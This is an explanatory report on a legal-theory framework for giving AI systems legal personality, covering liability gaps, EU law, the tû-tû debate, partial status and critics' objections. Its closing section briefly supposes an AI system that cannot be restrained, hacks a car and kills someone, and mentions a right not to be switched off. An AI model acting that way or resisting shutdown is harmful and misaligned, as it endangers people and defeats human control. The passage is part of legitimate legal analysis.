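# Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor's framework for AI legal personality

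## Legal personality and the problem the authors set out to solve

Legal personality, also called legal personhood, is the status of being a person in law. A legal person can hold rights and owe duties, and so can own a house, sign a contract or go to court. Lawyers distinguish natural persons, who are human beings, from juristic persons, which are other entities that a legal system has given this status. Companies are the most familiar juristic persons, but associations, churches and states also qualify, and a few countries have added temples and rivers. Legal scholars have debated since the 1980s whether artificial intelligence systems could or should become legal persons too.

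In *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI* (2021), Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor proposed a way to think through that question. All three taught or researched law at the University of Bologna, and their article appeared in the journal *Jurisprudence*. They think lawyers need to clarify the concept of legal personality before they can usefully argue about values. They do not say which AI systems deserve to be persons, or offer an overarching argument for making any system one.

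### What a person in law can hold

The usual vocabulary for rights and duties comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who sorted them into matching pairs in 1913. If Anna lends Ben 100 euros until Friday, she has a right to repayment and he has a duty to repay her. These are the same relation described from each side, so Anna's right can't exist without Ben's duty. A liberty is the absence of a duty, such as Anna's freedom to spend her own money as she likes. A power is the ability to change someone's legal situation. Anna has the power to cancel the debt, and Ben has the matching liability, which in Hohfeld's sense means only that she can change his legal situation in this way. (Lawyers more often use "liability" for the obligation to pay for harm, and this report uses it that way from here on.) Rights, duties, liberties, powers and liabilities in Hohfeld's sense are all legal positions.

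On the bundle view, being a person in law means having a collection of legal positions, which varies from one kind of person to another. An adult can marry, buy a flat, sign the mortgage and sue the builder over a leaking roof. A seven-year-old can own the same flat, perhaps by inheritance, but a guardian has to sign the lease and bring the lawsuit. A company can buy, let and sue through its directors, but it cannot marry, and EU data protection law gives it no data protection rights. In a later book chapter, *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor treat the adult's bundle as the standard case and the others as variations on it. An AI system with a bundle like a child's would be protected from harm but could not make contracts on its own initiative. With a bundle like a company's, it could make contracts and sue but would have much less protection.

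### Which systems, and why they differ from other tools

The 2021 article concerns only artificial agents that pursue goals autonomously. A designer or user may set the overall goal, but the system chooses the intermediate goals and the steps towards them, adjusting those choices to its surroundings. This excludes translation programs and programs that identify objects in photographs, although both count as AI. Shopping bots, driverless vehicles and care robots can qualify if they choose among alternatives, have significant effects in the digital or physical world, and communicate. Because the test concerns what a system does, the same language model could fail it when translating a contract and pass it when negotiating one. Autonomy comes in degrees. The better a system copes with incomplete information, the less its behaviour depends on its programmer's instructions.

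Much of the reasoning about why this matters legally goes back to Sartor's earlier article, *Cognitive automata and the law* (2009). In it, he considered software agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks for a user who does not review each step. To explain how the other people in a deal can make sense of what such a program does, Sartor drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting behaviour. People can use physics to predict that a dropped stone will fall, and knowledge of a lighter's design to predict that pressing the button will make a spark. For more complicated things, they take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means assuming that the thing has goals and beliefs and will act sensibly on them.

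Sartor's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its opponent doesn't know the electrical state of its circuits, and knowing that the designers wanted it to play well does not reveal its next move. Even the programmers cannot run the code in their heads. The opponent therefore has to reason as if about a human player who wants the rook, sees that it is undefended, and so will take it. A customer in an online shop with an animated sales assistant is in much the same position. She cannot read the assistant's code, and the owner's intentions would not help her because the owner has never thought about this particular sale, so she has to assume that the program means what it tells her.

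None of this requires the software to be conscious, and Sartor rejects the idea that having intentions depends on consciousness. Whether software can have intentions matters in practice because contract law uses many mental terms, such as intention, mistake and deceit. He imagines a program that sells old jewellery from a database in which an expert has wrongly listed a gold ring as silver. The program offers the ring for 20 euros, beside a photograph in which the words "solid gold 18 K" are easy to read. A human seller who made that mistake could generally escape the contract, since the buyer could see the error. But if a program cannot have false beliefs, nobody made a mistake and the buyer keeps the ring. Sartor thought such results could be absurd and that lawyers should attribute beliefs and intentions to the program.

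The rights and duties would still fall on the user, who chose to delegate the task. In 2009 Sartor saw no need to make software agents legal persons and considered it inadvisable for the time being. He thought a company that traded through the software would serve the same purpose more easily and with less risk.

### The liability gap

Twelve years later he and his co-authors were less sure that existing arrangements would remain adequate. Their main practical worry is the liability gap, where an AI system causes harm and no human can fairly be held liable under existing rules.

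1. An AI system causes a car crash or a loss in online trading. It had no defect when it went on the market, and its user handled it with all due care. It went wrong because its input data misled it, or because the circumstances lay beyond what it had learned. Competent human experts sometimes fail in the same way.
2. Fault liability makes people pay for harm that they caused by carelessness. Here the user was careful and could not have foreseen what the system would do, so there is nobody at fault.
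3. Strict liability makes someone pay regardless of fault. If that someone is the user or owner, the rule may be too harsh, especially when the damage is unexpectedly large.
4. If the producer pays instead, the rule may discourage companies from developing such systems at all.
5. So either a human pays for something that he or she could not reasonably have prevented, or nobody pays.

Criminal law makes matters worse, since the human who used the system may lack the state of mind that the crime requires.

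Only step 2 produces a literal gap. In steps 3 and 4 somebody does pay, and the complaint is that the wrong person pays or that the rule has bad side effects. Legislatures impose strict liability fairly often, for motor vehicles among other things, knowing that it will sometimes fall on careful people. The argument therefore depends largely on whether strict liability for AI would be unfair in some further way. Novelli and colleagues present the point only as a risk.

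They also consider using a company as the system's legal vehicle, which Sartor preferred in 2009. The company would own the assets, act through the AI and pay the resulting debts. Italian law offers a variant in which a company sets aside part of its assets for a particular AI-driven business. They object that autonomous systems will multiply, and that a dedicated company for each might be costly, inefficient and in some cases a tax burden. Making the system itself a legal person could provide the same separate fund for creditors.

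This objection does not seem strong as it stands. One company can operate a whole fleet, and making each AI a legal person would bring burdens of its own, since somebody would have to identify each one and provide it with money.

### Are the gaps real?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, calls accountability gaps "often overstated". He also objects that, even where a gap exists, making AI systems persons would take responsibility away from the people and companies who bear it now and give them a reason to shift risk onto the new electronic persons. He maintains this position in *From Slaves to Synths* (2026). For the near term, he would have lawmakers require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security against possible harm, with corporate structures available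 if AI systems turn out to need them.

Meanwhile, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group set up by the European Commission, concluded in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) that AI systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. It argued that harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks attributable to existing persons, and that where it cannot, new laws directed at individuals are better than a new category of person. The group gave the example of a driverless car that is itself liable for accidents. The car can pay only if someone insures it or gives it assets. If the assets are too small, victims will pursue whoever benefits from the car, and if they are enough to match what victims receive today, making the car a person was a formality.

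The group did not think existing law was good enough, though. In another of its examples, which closely resembles the liability gap, a hospital's surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction unrelated to the robot's condition on delivery. The hospital and its staff have taken every possible care. The patient might get nothing, although the hospital would have to pay for comparable misconduct by a human surgeon. The group proposed making operators liable for such machines as employers are liable for their staff. For machines that move about in public and can do serious damage, it recommended strict liability for the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation, with compulsory insurance where appropriate.

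Sartor had drawn the same comparison with employers in 2009, when he argued that a user's liability should depend partly on what the software agent intended or carelessly overlooked. So some legal systems do have gaps, but these can be closed without giving AI systems legal personality. Insurance also makes unexpectedly large damages much less of a concern, although the experts warn that catastrophic losses may not be fully insurable. Novelli and colleagues accept that existing rules can deal with some of the risks and that caution is reasonable for early systems, but they suspect that caution will stop being enough as autonomy increases. The surgical robot example does not show whether they are right.

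### European law from 2017 to 2026

The idea of AI personality reached European politics on 16 February 2017, when the European Parliament (2017) passed a resolution asking the Commission to examine possible solutions for harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and limited liability for those who paid into a fund. The last option was a special legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Parliament also stated that, for now, responsibility must lie with a human.

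Even this tentative request proved highly controversial, and the Commission did not take it up. Novelli and colleagues point out that the EU also has no competence to decide who counts as a person in national law, which is a matter for the member states.

EU lawmakers worked instead on the liability of people and companies. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for non-contractual claims. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to drop the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes its reason, "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. EAPIL's *European Commission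 Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice of withdrawal appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025.

The new Product Liability Directive survived. It makes producers strictly liable for defective products, and Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* notes that the revision brought software within its scope. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive remains in force until then and will continue to govern products sold earlier. Because liability still depends on a defect, someone injured by a faulty AI system will have a claim against its producer, but national law will still govern cases where the system had no defect and its user took care.

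Anyone who wants AI systems to be legal persons because they find those national rules inadequate still has to say what such a person would be. Novelli and colleagues see three difficulties in doing so. AI systems differ so much in their tasks, risks and autonomy that no single set of rights and duties would suit them all. Criminal lawyers and company lawyers mean slightly different things by personhood. Each country also has its own rules about who is a person, which matters a great deal in a place like Europe. Two lawyers can therefore disagree about "AI personality" while having different proposals in mind. Novelli and colleagues try to sort out this confusion with a framework that separates the legal rules on personality from the reasons behind them.

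## How the framework takes legal personality apart

### Three notions of personality

Novelli and colleagues use "legal personality" for three things. The least demanding is legal subjectivity, which something has if at least one legal rule gives it a right or a duty, or would do so once certain facts occurred. For example, an unborn child has legal subjectivity if it can inherit a house on condition of being born alive.

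A personality status is a set of rules that gives one kind of entity particular rights and duties, or sets out how such entities can acquire them. A legal system can contain many statuses. Human beings have the broadest, since they hold fundamental rights and can acquire every kind of legal position that general laws provide for, with some limits for people who lack capacity. Companies have a narrower status that mainly covers economic dealings. Animals, unborn children and rivers may have even narrower ones, and humans would have to exercise their rights for them.

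General personality, the central notion, is what lawyers usually mean when they call something a person. It is the general ability to acquire economic rights and obligations, for instance by signing a contract or damaging somebody's car. Humans and companies both have it. Humans also hold human rights, form family relationships and answer to the criminal law, which in some countries applies to companies only to a limited extent.

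Statuses also vary by area of law. A company that is a person in property law may not be one in criminal law. Criminal lawyers consider whether a defendant could reason and choose important, while religious and moral ideas about the sacredness of life have strongly influenced medical law. There may therefore be good reasons to treat something as a person in medical law but not in criminal law.

A small bundle can be unfavourable to its holder. Novelli's doctoral thesis, *AI and Legal Personhood* (2022), gives the examples of slaves and of animals in medieval trials. Both bore responsibility for what they did but lacked the rights that normally go with being a person.

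The framework divides personality into statuses, each with its own bundle of capacities. It does not set out independent capacities from which a legislature could choose, for example, the ability to own property but not the ability to sue. A legislature can create a new status with a smaller bundle, but Novelli and colleagues do not list the capacities individually or work out which could exist without the others.

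### Conditions, consequences and reasons

For any personality status, Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor ask which facts make something a person (the trigger conditions), what follows from being one (the legal implications), and why those facts should have those consequences (the background reasons). For example, registration makes a company a person, so it can own a warehouse and owe money to its suppliers. The background reasons are mostly economic, since people can manage a shared business more efficiently if the business has its own assets and debts.

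Lawyers can look for the trigger conditions and legal implications in the rules in force, although they often disagree about those too. The rules rarely settle the background reasons. Novelli and colleagues think the long-running argument over who should be a person, which now includes AI systems, is mainly about these reasons. Legal subjectivity leaves open which right or duty something has and how it acquired that right or duty, so it has no particular trigger conditions or implications. Novelli and colleagues therefore do not count it as a legal institution in its own right.

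### Personality as a junction between rules

The simplest way to connect trigger conditions with legal implications is to treat a legal concept as a junction between them. This idea goes back to the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, who in 1951 invented a South Pacific tribe with the word "tû-tû". Brożek (2015) reconstructs the argument in *On tû-tû*. A member of the tribe becomes tû-tû by encountering his mother-in-law, killing a totem animal or eating the chief's food. Anyone who is tû-tû must go through a purification ceremony.

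Ross concluded that "tû-tû" refers to nothing and is merely a convenient way to present rules, and he thought the same of "ownership". If "tû-tû" referred to having done one of the three forbidden things, the rule that a man who eats the chief's food becomes tû-tû would be empty, because it would mean only that a man who has done a forbidden thing has done a forbidden thing. If it referred to needing purification, the rule that people who are tû-tû need purification would be empty in the same way. If the word changed its meaning from one rule to the other, nobody could combine the two rules to conclude that the man who ate the chief's food needs purification.

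Brożek replies that, by this argument, almost no word would refer to anything. If mangoes are food, and the tribe has a rule that people must share food, then "food" links a condition to a consequence just as "tû-tû" does, and by Ross's reasoning it too would refer to nothing. Brożek's objection seems right, because Ross showed only that lawyers can do without believing in some further thing called ownership, not that no such thing exists.

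Sartor (2009), in *Legal Concepts as Inferential Nodes and Ontological Categories*, adopts Ross's idea of a junction but not his conclusion that such terms are meaningless. Sartor describes a legal concept as a node in a network of inferences, with facts leading in and legal consequences leading out. He also points out that being able to eliminate a term does not prove it meaningless, since people can often describe the same subject in several equivalent ways. Personality fits the description of a node well. The rule that whoever wrongfully harms another must compensate the victim has an unstated condition that both are persons.

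Sartor distinguishes understanding a concept from believing that it applies. To understand it, one only needs to know the conditions that trigger it and the consequences that follow. As Novelli explains, someone can understand the concept of patriarchal marriage, in which a wedding ceremony gives the husband power over his wife, without accepting that any current legal system contains it. A lawyer can likewise work out what an "electronic person" would own and owe without thinking that any exist.

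The practical advantage of a node is that it saves rules. Suppose a country has three ways of becoming a person: being human, registering as a company, and gaining official recognition as an association. Suppose also that every person can own property, make contracts and go to court, and must pay for the harm it wrongfully causes. Without the concept of a person, lawmakers would need a separate rule joining each condition to each consequence:

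3 conditions × 4 consequences = 12 rules

With the concept, three rules settle who is a person and four settle what follows:

3 conditions + 4 consequences = 7 rules

In general, linking *m* conditions to *n* consequences takes *m* × *n* direct rules, or *m* + *n* rules through a node, a calculation that Sartor credits to Anders Wedberg. If the country later makes rivers persons, it needs one new rule instead of four. But the saving depends on having several consequences. Ross's tribe, whose only consequence is the purification ceremony, needs four rules with the word "tû-tû" and three without it. Brożek extends the example so that people who are tû-tû are also unfit to fight or hunt, and the tribe then needs six rules with the word and nine without it.

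If the lawmakers now add a fifth consequence, that a person can marry, they need only one more rule, but that rule also lets companies marry. The node saves rules because its consequences don't depend on how something became a person, so whatever follows for one person follows for all. The lawmakers can solve this problem by using more than one node. Humans, companies and associations can share general personality, with its four economic consequences, while a separate human status lets humans marry.

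Lawmakers could instead keep a single node and add an exception for companies. Novelli and colleagues accept that legal inferences can have exceptions, and this would be simpler if marriage were the only issue. It would work badly for rivers or animals, because most of the rules on persons would need an exception for them. The case for several statuses therefore rests partly on convenience.

The human status has only one condition, being human, so using it as an intermediate step doesn't reduce the number of rules. Lawmakers who group marriage and human rights under this status must have some other reason for doing so.

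### What the network leaves out

Novelli and colleagues argue that the inferential account covers the trigger conditions and legal implications but leaves out the background reasons. It therefore gives no grounds for rejecting a network in which desk lamps could sign contracts. The account also makes legal concepts look more static than they are, since in practice lawyers adjust them as morals, politics and the economy change.

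Brożek uses another example to show how useful such concepts are, but it also shows the difficulty. A man in Ross's tribe has killed an animal that was not a totem but was the chief's only source of meat. No rule covers this, but the elders can still reason that the case is close to killing a totem animal and to eating the chief's food, and so send the man for purification. To judge that the cases are close, though, they need some idea of what was wrong with the original acts, which the network doesn't provide.

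Novelli and colleagues then draw on the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, who saw contracts, marriages and legal persons as institutions governed by three kinds of rule. Institutive rules create an instance of the institution. For example, if several people put money into a common fund for a shared purpose, an association with legal personality comes into being. Consequential rules determine what follows while it exists, such as its responsibility for any damage it causes. Terminative rules bring it to an end, perhaps because its purpose has become unattainable. MacCormick's account adds to the network of inferences an explanation of how a legal person begins and ends, which matters for anything that people can create and dissolve.

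MacCormick did not think these rules were enough, since every institution has them and they do not show what a particular institution is for. To understand corporations, he thought, one also has to know that they exist to hold property and meet obligations separately from their members. But Novelli objects that MacCormick never specified how such purposes fit with the rules.

Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor use a thought experiment by the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer, who imagined a people, the Ruritanians, playing chess by our rules as a religious ritual. Each community has one board, and nobody may play for fun. The audience is relieved when white beats black, because this is a sign of prosperity, but no one congratulates the player. The Ruritanians have no concept of victory or defeat in our sense. Because they follow the same rules as we do, the rules alone cannot make our chess a contest.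 Victory and defeat come from the wider practice of playing competitive games.

Such ideas are called meta-institutional concepts, meaning that they come from outside the rules that presuppose them. For legal personality, the candidates include agency, sentience, humanity, environmental value and economic expediency. A rule that lets persons make contracts presupposes that they can communicate, deliberate and act on their obligations. A status that only protects its holder presupposes something else, such as vulnerability. Lawmakers who start from different concepts will therefore create different statuses.

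Lawmakers who start from the same concept may still write different rules. Novelli borrows an example from the philosopher Andrei Marmor. Early medieval Christian and Islamic artists both worked to glorify God, but Christian artists told stories in pictures and Islamic artists used ornament. Similarly, two countries might agree that animals deserve protection for their own sake but give them quite different rights.

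"Presuppose" may be too strong a word for what happens in law. A newborn baby is a person although it cannot deliberate, and a guardian acts for it. Agency explains why the rules on contracts suit most of the people they apply to, but a person need not have it. Novelli and colleagues can accept this, since they treat the presuppositions as a changing family of moral and social ideas. But the chess example then shows only that rules need a background, not which background the rules on personality need.

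Metaphysicians have their own terms for these two levels. A banknote is a euro note because a central bank validly issued it, and they say that the issuing "grounds" its being a euro note, which is different from causing it. A further fact, such as European legislation or public acceptance of the rule, explains why issue by a central bank counts. Brian Epstein calls this second relation anchoring, while Jonathan Schaffer thinks it is also grounding. Novelli and colleagues take no side, because both philosophers accept the two levels and the framework needs nothing more. In his thesis, Novelli finds Epstein's distinction convincing but not essential.

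### Legalists, realists and pluralists

Separating the rules from the reasons behind them also helps with an old dispute about who can be a person. Legalists hold that anything can be a person if a legal system treats it as one. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen even said that a person is just a set of rights and duties, as a tree is just its trunk, branches and blossoms. Realists hold that some essential property justifies personality in every legal system, but they disagree about whether it is the sacredness of human life, sentience, rationality, or membership of a community whose members recognise one another.

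Novelli and colleagues think the legalists are right that each legal system sets its own trigger conditions and legal implications. But a legislator deciding whether to make AI systems persons learns very little from being told that she can. Realist theories help her more, provided that she treats them as suggestions about background reasons rather than truths that override the law.

The framework's realism is therefore mild at most. In *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, Banaś (2025) distinguishes strong from weak realism. Strong realism holds that something is a legal person if and only if it meets the right criterion, while weak realism holds that meeting the criterion gives a just legal system a moral reason to recognise it as one. Novelli and colleagues could accept something like the weak version, with several criteria and with economic as well as moral reasons. Novelli calls his preferred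 theory moderately legalist, meaning that social practice determines what counts as law but moral judgements can still affect the content of particular rules.

Novelli and colleagues are also pluralists, who hold that the rules on legal personality and the reasons for them can differ from one kind of person to another. A monist thinks that one set of conditions always makes something a person, with the same consequences and for the same reason. Realists tend towards monism because each usually favours a single property, but no single property seems to pick out the right group. If rationality is the test, small children and severely mentally disabled adults may fail it while some animals do as well or better, a difficulty that philosophers call the argument from marginal cases. Companies owe their status largely to economic convenience.

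This view seems more plausible, but they still have to explain why all these statuses share a name. The legal theorist Richard Tur observed that two legal persons might have no rights or duties in common. Banaś asks whether legal personhood is then one institution or several, and finds little discussion of the question in the literature.

The 2021 article calls personality a cluster concept, since it can arise in different ways and have different effects. Novelli rejects that description in his thesis and argues that holding legal positions is both necessary and sufficient for being a person in law, which is close to what the legal philosopher Visa Kurki calls the Orthodox View. On this account "person" is general, not vague, just as "friend" is general because it leaves open someone's age and nationality. This gives every status a little in common, but it doesn't explain why we should expect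 the reasons for making a bank a person to be relevant to a river or a robot.

### Can legal subjectivity do two jobs?

Novelli and colleagues put a middle layer, legal subjectivity, between the rules and the background reasons. People disagree about the background reasons, which are often too indeterminate to settle what the rules should be. Moral philosophers deal with a similar problem by using mid-level principles. For example, two doctors may disagree about the foundations of ethics and still agree that patients must consent to surgery. Legal subjectivity has the role of such a principle in debates about personality. Italian lawyers already use the term for unborn children and for condominiums, the collective bodies of flat owners in a building.

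The term "legal subject" has two uses. The descriptive use means that something already has at least one legal position. The programmatic use means that it ought to acquire a broader personality status.

These claims need different evidence. Suppose a statute required automated trading programs themselves to keep records of their deals. Each program would then be a legal subject in the descriptive sense, as anyone could confirm by reading the statute. It would not follow that the programs should own money or make contracts in their own names. Someone arguing for that would have to give a reason, for instance that it would better protect the people who trade with them. If both claims go by the same name, a legislator who votes for the record-keeping duty may seem to have conceded something about personality.

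An existing legal position can still help show whether others are justified. Whoever wrote the rule behind it presumably had a purpose, which may also support other positions. If a court protects an unborn child because the child has interests of its own, those interests may justify other protections too. The interests would then support the larger status, and the label "legal subject" would add no further support. But the purpose may also justify nothing beyond the existing rule. For example, regulators who want records of automated trades don't need the program to own anything.

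So one concept can serve both purposes only if its users say each time which one they mean, and they have little incentive to do so when the term is meant to bring opposing sides together. Two terms would be safer. Novelli moves in this direction in his thesis, where the thinnest notion of personality is close to legal subjectivity but no longer the same. Lawyers could then use "thinnest personality" for what something already has and "legal subjectivity" for the claim that it is a candidate for more, a claim they would have to defend with background reasons.

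## How the framework would extend legal status to AI by degrees

### The steps in order

Suppose a legislator is considering whether delivery robots should be legal persons. Under Novelli and colleagues' framework, she would start with the background reasons, checking whether the robots have any of the properties that people have offered as grounds for personality, such as cognitive capacity, the ability to communicate or a social role. No single property is enough to justify personality. Cognitive capacity counts in favour of advanced AI systems, and perhaps so does their ability to make some social and economic dealings easier.

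She then weighs the good and bad effects of giving the robots general personality. These effects can extend well beyond the original problem. If a country made unborn children legal persons, for instance, it would have to reconsider its rules on abortion, inheritance and medical liability.

She also considers whether some other legal arrangement would work better. Animal welfare laws can protect animals without making them persons, and compulsory insurance might be enough for people whom robots injure. Novelli and colleagues allow that personality could still be the better choice, since it may have rhetorical value even where other protections exist.

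If she still favours personality, she has to decide which rights and duties it includes. General personality is the default, and she adds to it or removes from it to suit the robots and her reasons for recognising them as persons.

This order is sensible, but the framework doesn't tell the legislator how to do the weighing. Novelli and colleagues note that someone might argue against personhood for animals because they are sentient but cannot understand their rights and duties, and against personhood for advanced AI systems because they are cognitively capable but feel nothing. Accepting both arguments would mean requiring both sentience and cognitive ability, and a company has neither except through its members. The legislator therefore has to decide which property matters for the status she has in mind.

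### Why legislators should decide, and what to do meanwhile

Novelli and colleagues think it would be inappropriate for courts to recognize some AI systems as having general personality by interpreting existing law, although courts could do so in principle. AI systems are new, and they differ so much from humans and companies that analogies are highly questionable. The decision is also politically important because it affects the role AI systems will play in society.

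Until legislators decide, lawyers could treat some autonomous systems as legal subjects. The law might then give these systems some protection, let them carry out certain legal acts, or limit their users' liability. People who reject AI personality could still accept this.

The precedent comes from Italy, where the Civil Code does not make the unborn child a person and abortion law is permissive. Italian judges nevertheless held that damages are due for injuries before birth, relying on rules in the Constitution and international law that protect human life. They reasoned that the unborn child is a legal subject, though not a person, and that the law takes its interests into account to some extent. Unincorporated associations are in a similar position, and whether a given kind of association is a person can vary by country.

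The law's treatment of the unborn child shows that a legal system can protect something without deciding to make it a person. But this is a fairly weak precedent for AI, because the judges could rely on constitutional rules about human life and were protecting the child's own interests, whereas a limit on users' liability would mainly protect users. Associations seem a closer parallel because their status also serves human purposes.

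Novelli and colleagues think this approach would ease the coordination problems between technologies, areas of law and countries. Legislators can use the test for relevant properties to identify the systems worth considering, then treat a shopping bot differently from a care robot. They can also create a status in contract law without creating one in criminal law. Because legal subjectivity has no fixed content, countries could recognise the same systems as legal subjects but give them different rights.

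Extending legal status by degrees works between countries mostly by requiring them to agree on less. But if Italian law let an AI purchasing agent own money and French law did not, a French supplier would still need to know which country's law applied, and he could not tell that from the shared label.

### From technical standards to personality

Novelli and colleagues think European legislators could create one or more special statuses for AI systems without making them full persons. To qualify, a system would have to meet technical standards, for example on transparency, safety and reliability, and reach certain levels of performance and autonomy. The law would recognise the system's contracts, even if the resulting rights and duties belonged to its owner or user. The law might also cap what owners and users have to pay when something goes wrong. People could then view the system as almost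 holding legal positions of its own.

In the last stage, owners and users are liable only up to the resources they have committed to the system, provided there is no fraud and they comply with the contract terms. Novelli and colleagues say the transition from legal subjectivity to full personality might then be taking place.

An invented example shows what a cap would do. A furniture workshop uses an AI agent to buy timber and commits a fund of 50,000 euros to it. The agent misinterprets unusual stock data and orders 80,000 euros of oak from a sawmill, cut to sizes that nobody can use. Nobody was careless or dishonest, the order is binding, and the workshop has enough money to pay. If there is insurance, it covers the 30,000 euros that the fund cannot.

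| Arrangement | Committed fund pays | Workshop's other money pays | Insurer pays | Sawmill loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | €50,000 | €30,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Cap at the fund | €50,000 | €0 | €0 | €30,000 |
| Cap plus compulsory insurance | €50,000 | €0 | €30,000 | €0 |

The cap moves 30,000 euros of the loss from the workshop, which chose to use the agent, to the sawmill, which did not. Insurance then moves that loss to an insurer, to which the workshop pays premiums. The insurance would protect the sawmill equally well if there were no cap and the agent had no legal status.

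Personality would also matter if the workshop went bankrupt over unrelated debts. The workshop's bank could claim part of the fund if the workshop still owned it, but if the agent were a person and owned the fund, the sawmill would be paid before the bank. Novelli (2022), in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context*, counts this priority among the advantages of personality. But a company can also give creditors this priority by setting aside assets for an AI-driven business, as Italian law permits.

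In that article, Novelli treats personality as a tool for serving human interests, regardless of whether AI systems deserve it. The people who develop, supply and use a system would contribute to its fund. The system could add to it by earning or investing money, and might buy its own insurance. The system would depend on humans much as a company does, and would have mainly duties and few rights.

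The fund would pay only for harm caused by the system's own autonomous behaviour, and careless humans would remain liable. Someone would then have to show that the failure was entirely the machine's, which Novelli admits may be difficult. He also accepts that if such failures are rare, ordinary strict liability might be enough. These are large concessions, because part of his case for personality is that it would make claims simpler for victims.

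### Mocanu's gradient

Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, examines partial legal capacity, a German concept from the 1930s. An entity with partial legal capacity has only the capacities that specific rules give it. The Nazi regime distorted the concept to take rights away from Jews. German courts later applied it to unborn children and to companies still being formed.

Lawyers who use this concept start with no legal capacities and justify each one they add by the thing's function, rather than starting with a full person and justifying each exclusion. Someone who wants an AI purchasing agent to make contracts therefore doesn't have to explain why it should lack workers' rights.

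Mocanu finds the bundle view helpful but dislikes the metaphor. A bundle sounds like a random collection, and removing one right never seems to turn it into something else, so any threshold for personality looks arbitrary. She suggests a gradient instead, on which something can be more or less of a person depending on the number and kinds of legal positions it holds. She compares this to mixing colours.

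The new metaphor doesn't solve the threshold problem, because a gradient has no obvious cut-off either. The comparison with colours also suggests that legal personality can't be measured on a single scale, since nobody can rank every colour from least to most. A child, for example, has more protection than a company but less power to make contracts, and it would be odd to call either more of a person.

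In *Degrees of AI Personhood*, Mocanu endorses a limited form of the framework, with practical conditions that Stephen Martin summarises in a post on the LessWrong forum, *Legal personhood for models Novelli et al and Mocanu*. Sufficiently capable systems could make binding transactions, but only with assets assigned to them, and those assets would also pay for any civil liability. The standard of care a system had to meet would depend on its technical certification, recorded on a shared digital ledger. Insurance might be compulsory, and the system's income would be taxable.

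### Would personality protect the makers?

Like Chesterman, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks companies could use AI persons to avoid liability, a point she made with two co-authors in 2017. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026), she goes further and says that nobody can build an artefact that is the peer of a human being, so making any artefact a legal person would break justice and democracy. She adds that anything a company can manufacture and quickly copy would become "just a vector of power for capital" if the law gave it responsibility.

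The objection that AI systems are not the peers of humans is weak against this framework, since companies are not the peers of humans either and can still be persons in law. A more serious problem is that AI agents can be copied. The workshop could replace its one agent with ten, each with a fund of 5,000 euros, and a supplier who dealt with one of them could then recover only that amount.

Novelli replies that courts could make people pay personally if they abused an AI system to avoid paying its debts, as courts sometimes do with companies by "piercing the corporate veil". A public register would show how much money each system had, and designers could prevent a system from making deals that its fund could not cover. Humans who deliberately caused harm through a system would remain liable. Each registered system would also have a protected digital signature, so an unregistered copy could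 not be passed off as the original.

These measures would help against fraud and would have protected the sawmill, which could have looked up the fund and refused the order. They would do less for a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot, because she cannot check a register first. She needs the law to require a minimum fund or insurance. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli and colleagues also acknowledge that one of the main reasons for corporate personality applies poorly to AI. Companies make it easier for people to invest in a shared venture, but the people around an AI system often have no such shared purpose.

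A related objection, which Novelli considers fairly well founded, is that manufacturers have less reason to make their systems safer if they bear less of the cost of accidents. He replies that car makers keep improving safety because buyers want safe cars and the law requires certified safety devices. But car makers are also liable for defects, so their behaviour doesn't show what would happen if that liability fell.

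Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, would give AI systems less legal personality as they become more autonomous. According to Martin, she reasons that if legal status grew with a system's abilities and protected its developers, the developers would have an incentive to release untested models more aggressively. Martin thinks technical standards and compulsory insurance would largely solve this problem. That would work only if regulators could write standards that reliably identify dangerous systems, which is hard when a system's behaviour is unpredictable.

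Novelli's position seems to have moved towards Banteka's. His 2022 article reserved personality mainly for systems that are unpredictable and have a serious social impact, which he associated with the EU's high-risk category. *AI as Legal Persons*, which he wrote with colleagues, suggests almost the reverse. A virtual assistant for routine tasks might have limited legal autonomy, while higher-risk systems might need less. Novelli and his colleagues still differ from Banteka because they focus on risk rather than autonomy. An agent that buys stationery without supervision on a small budget, for example, is highly autonomous but not very dangerous.

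### Criminal law and the welfare of AI systems

Martin thinks the framework concentrates on civil liability and neglects criminal law. Nobody can imprison a company, but the police can arrest the directors who used it to commit a crime. An AI system, however, may be impossible to restrain once it is in use. If one hacked a driverless car and killed someone, seizing its money would not stop it from killing again.

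Novelli and colleagues can reply that a legislature could let a purchasing agent make contracts without making it a person in criminal law. Any human who used it to commit a crime would still be answerable. They say little about crime themselves but cite *AI Systems under Criminal Law*, a 2020 article by Sartor and Francesca Lagioia.

This doesn't fully answer Martin, who worries about physical control. However, an AI system with no legal status could also hack a car, so the danger comes mainly from what the system can do. Legal status would increase the danger if it gave the system money and contacts it could use to cause harm, or a right not to be switched off. Novelli suggests cancelling a system's digital signature if it changes itself too much, which would end its power to make valid contracts but would not necessarily stop the machine.

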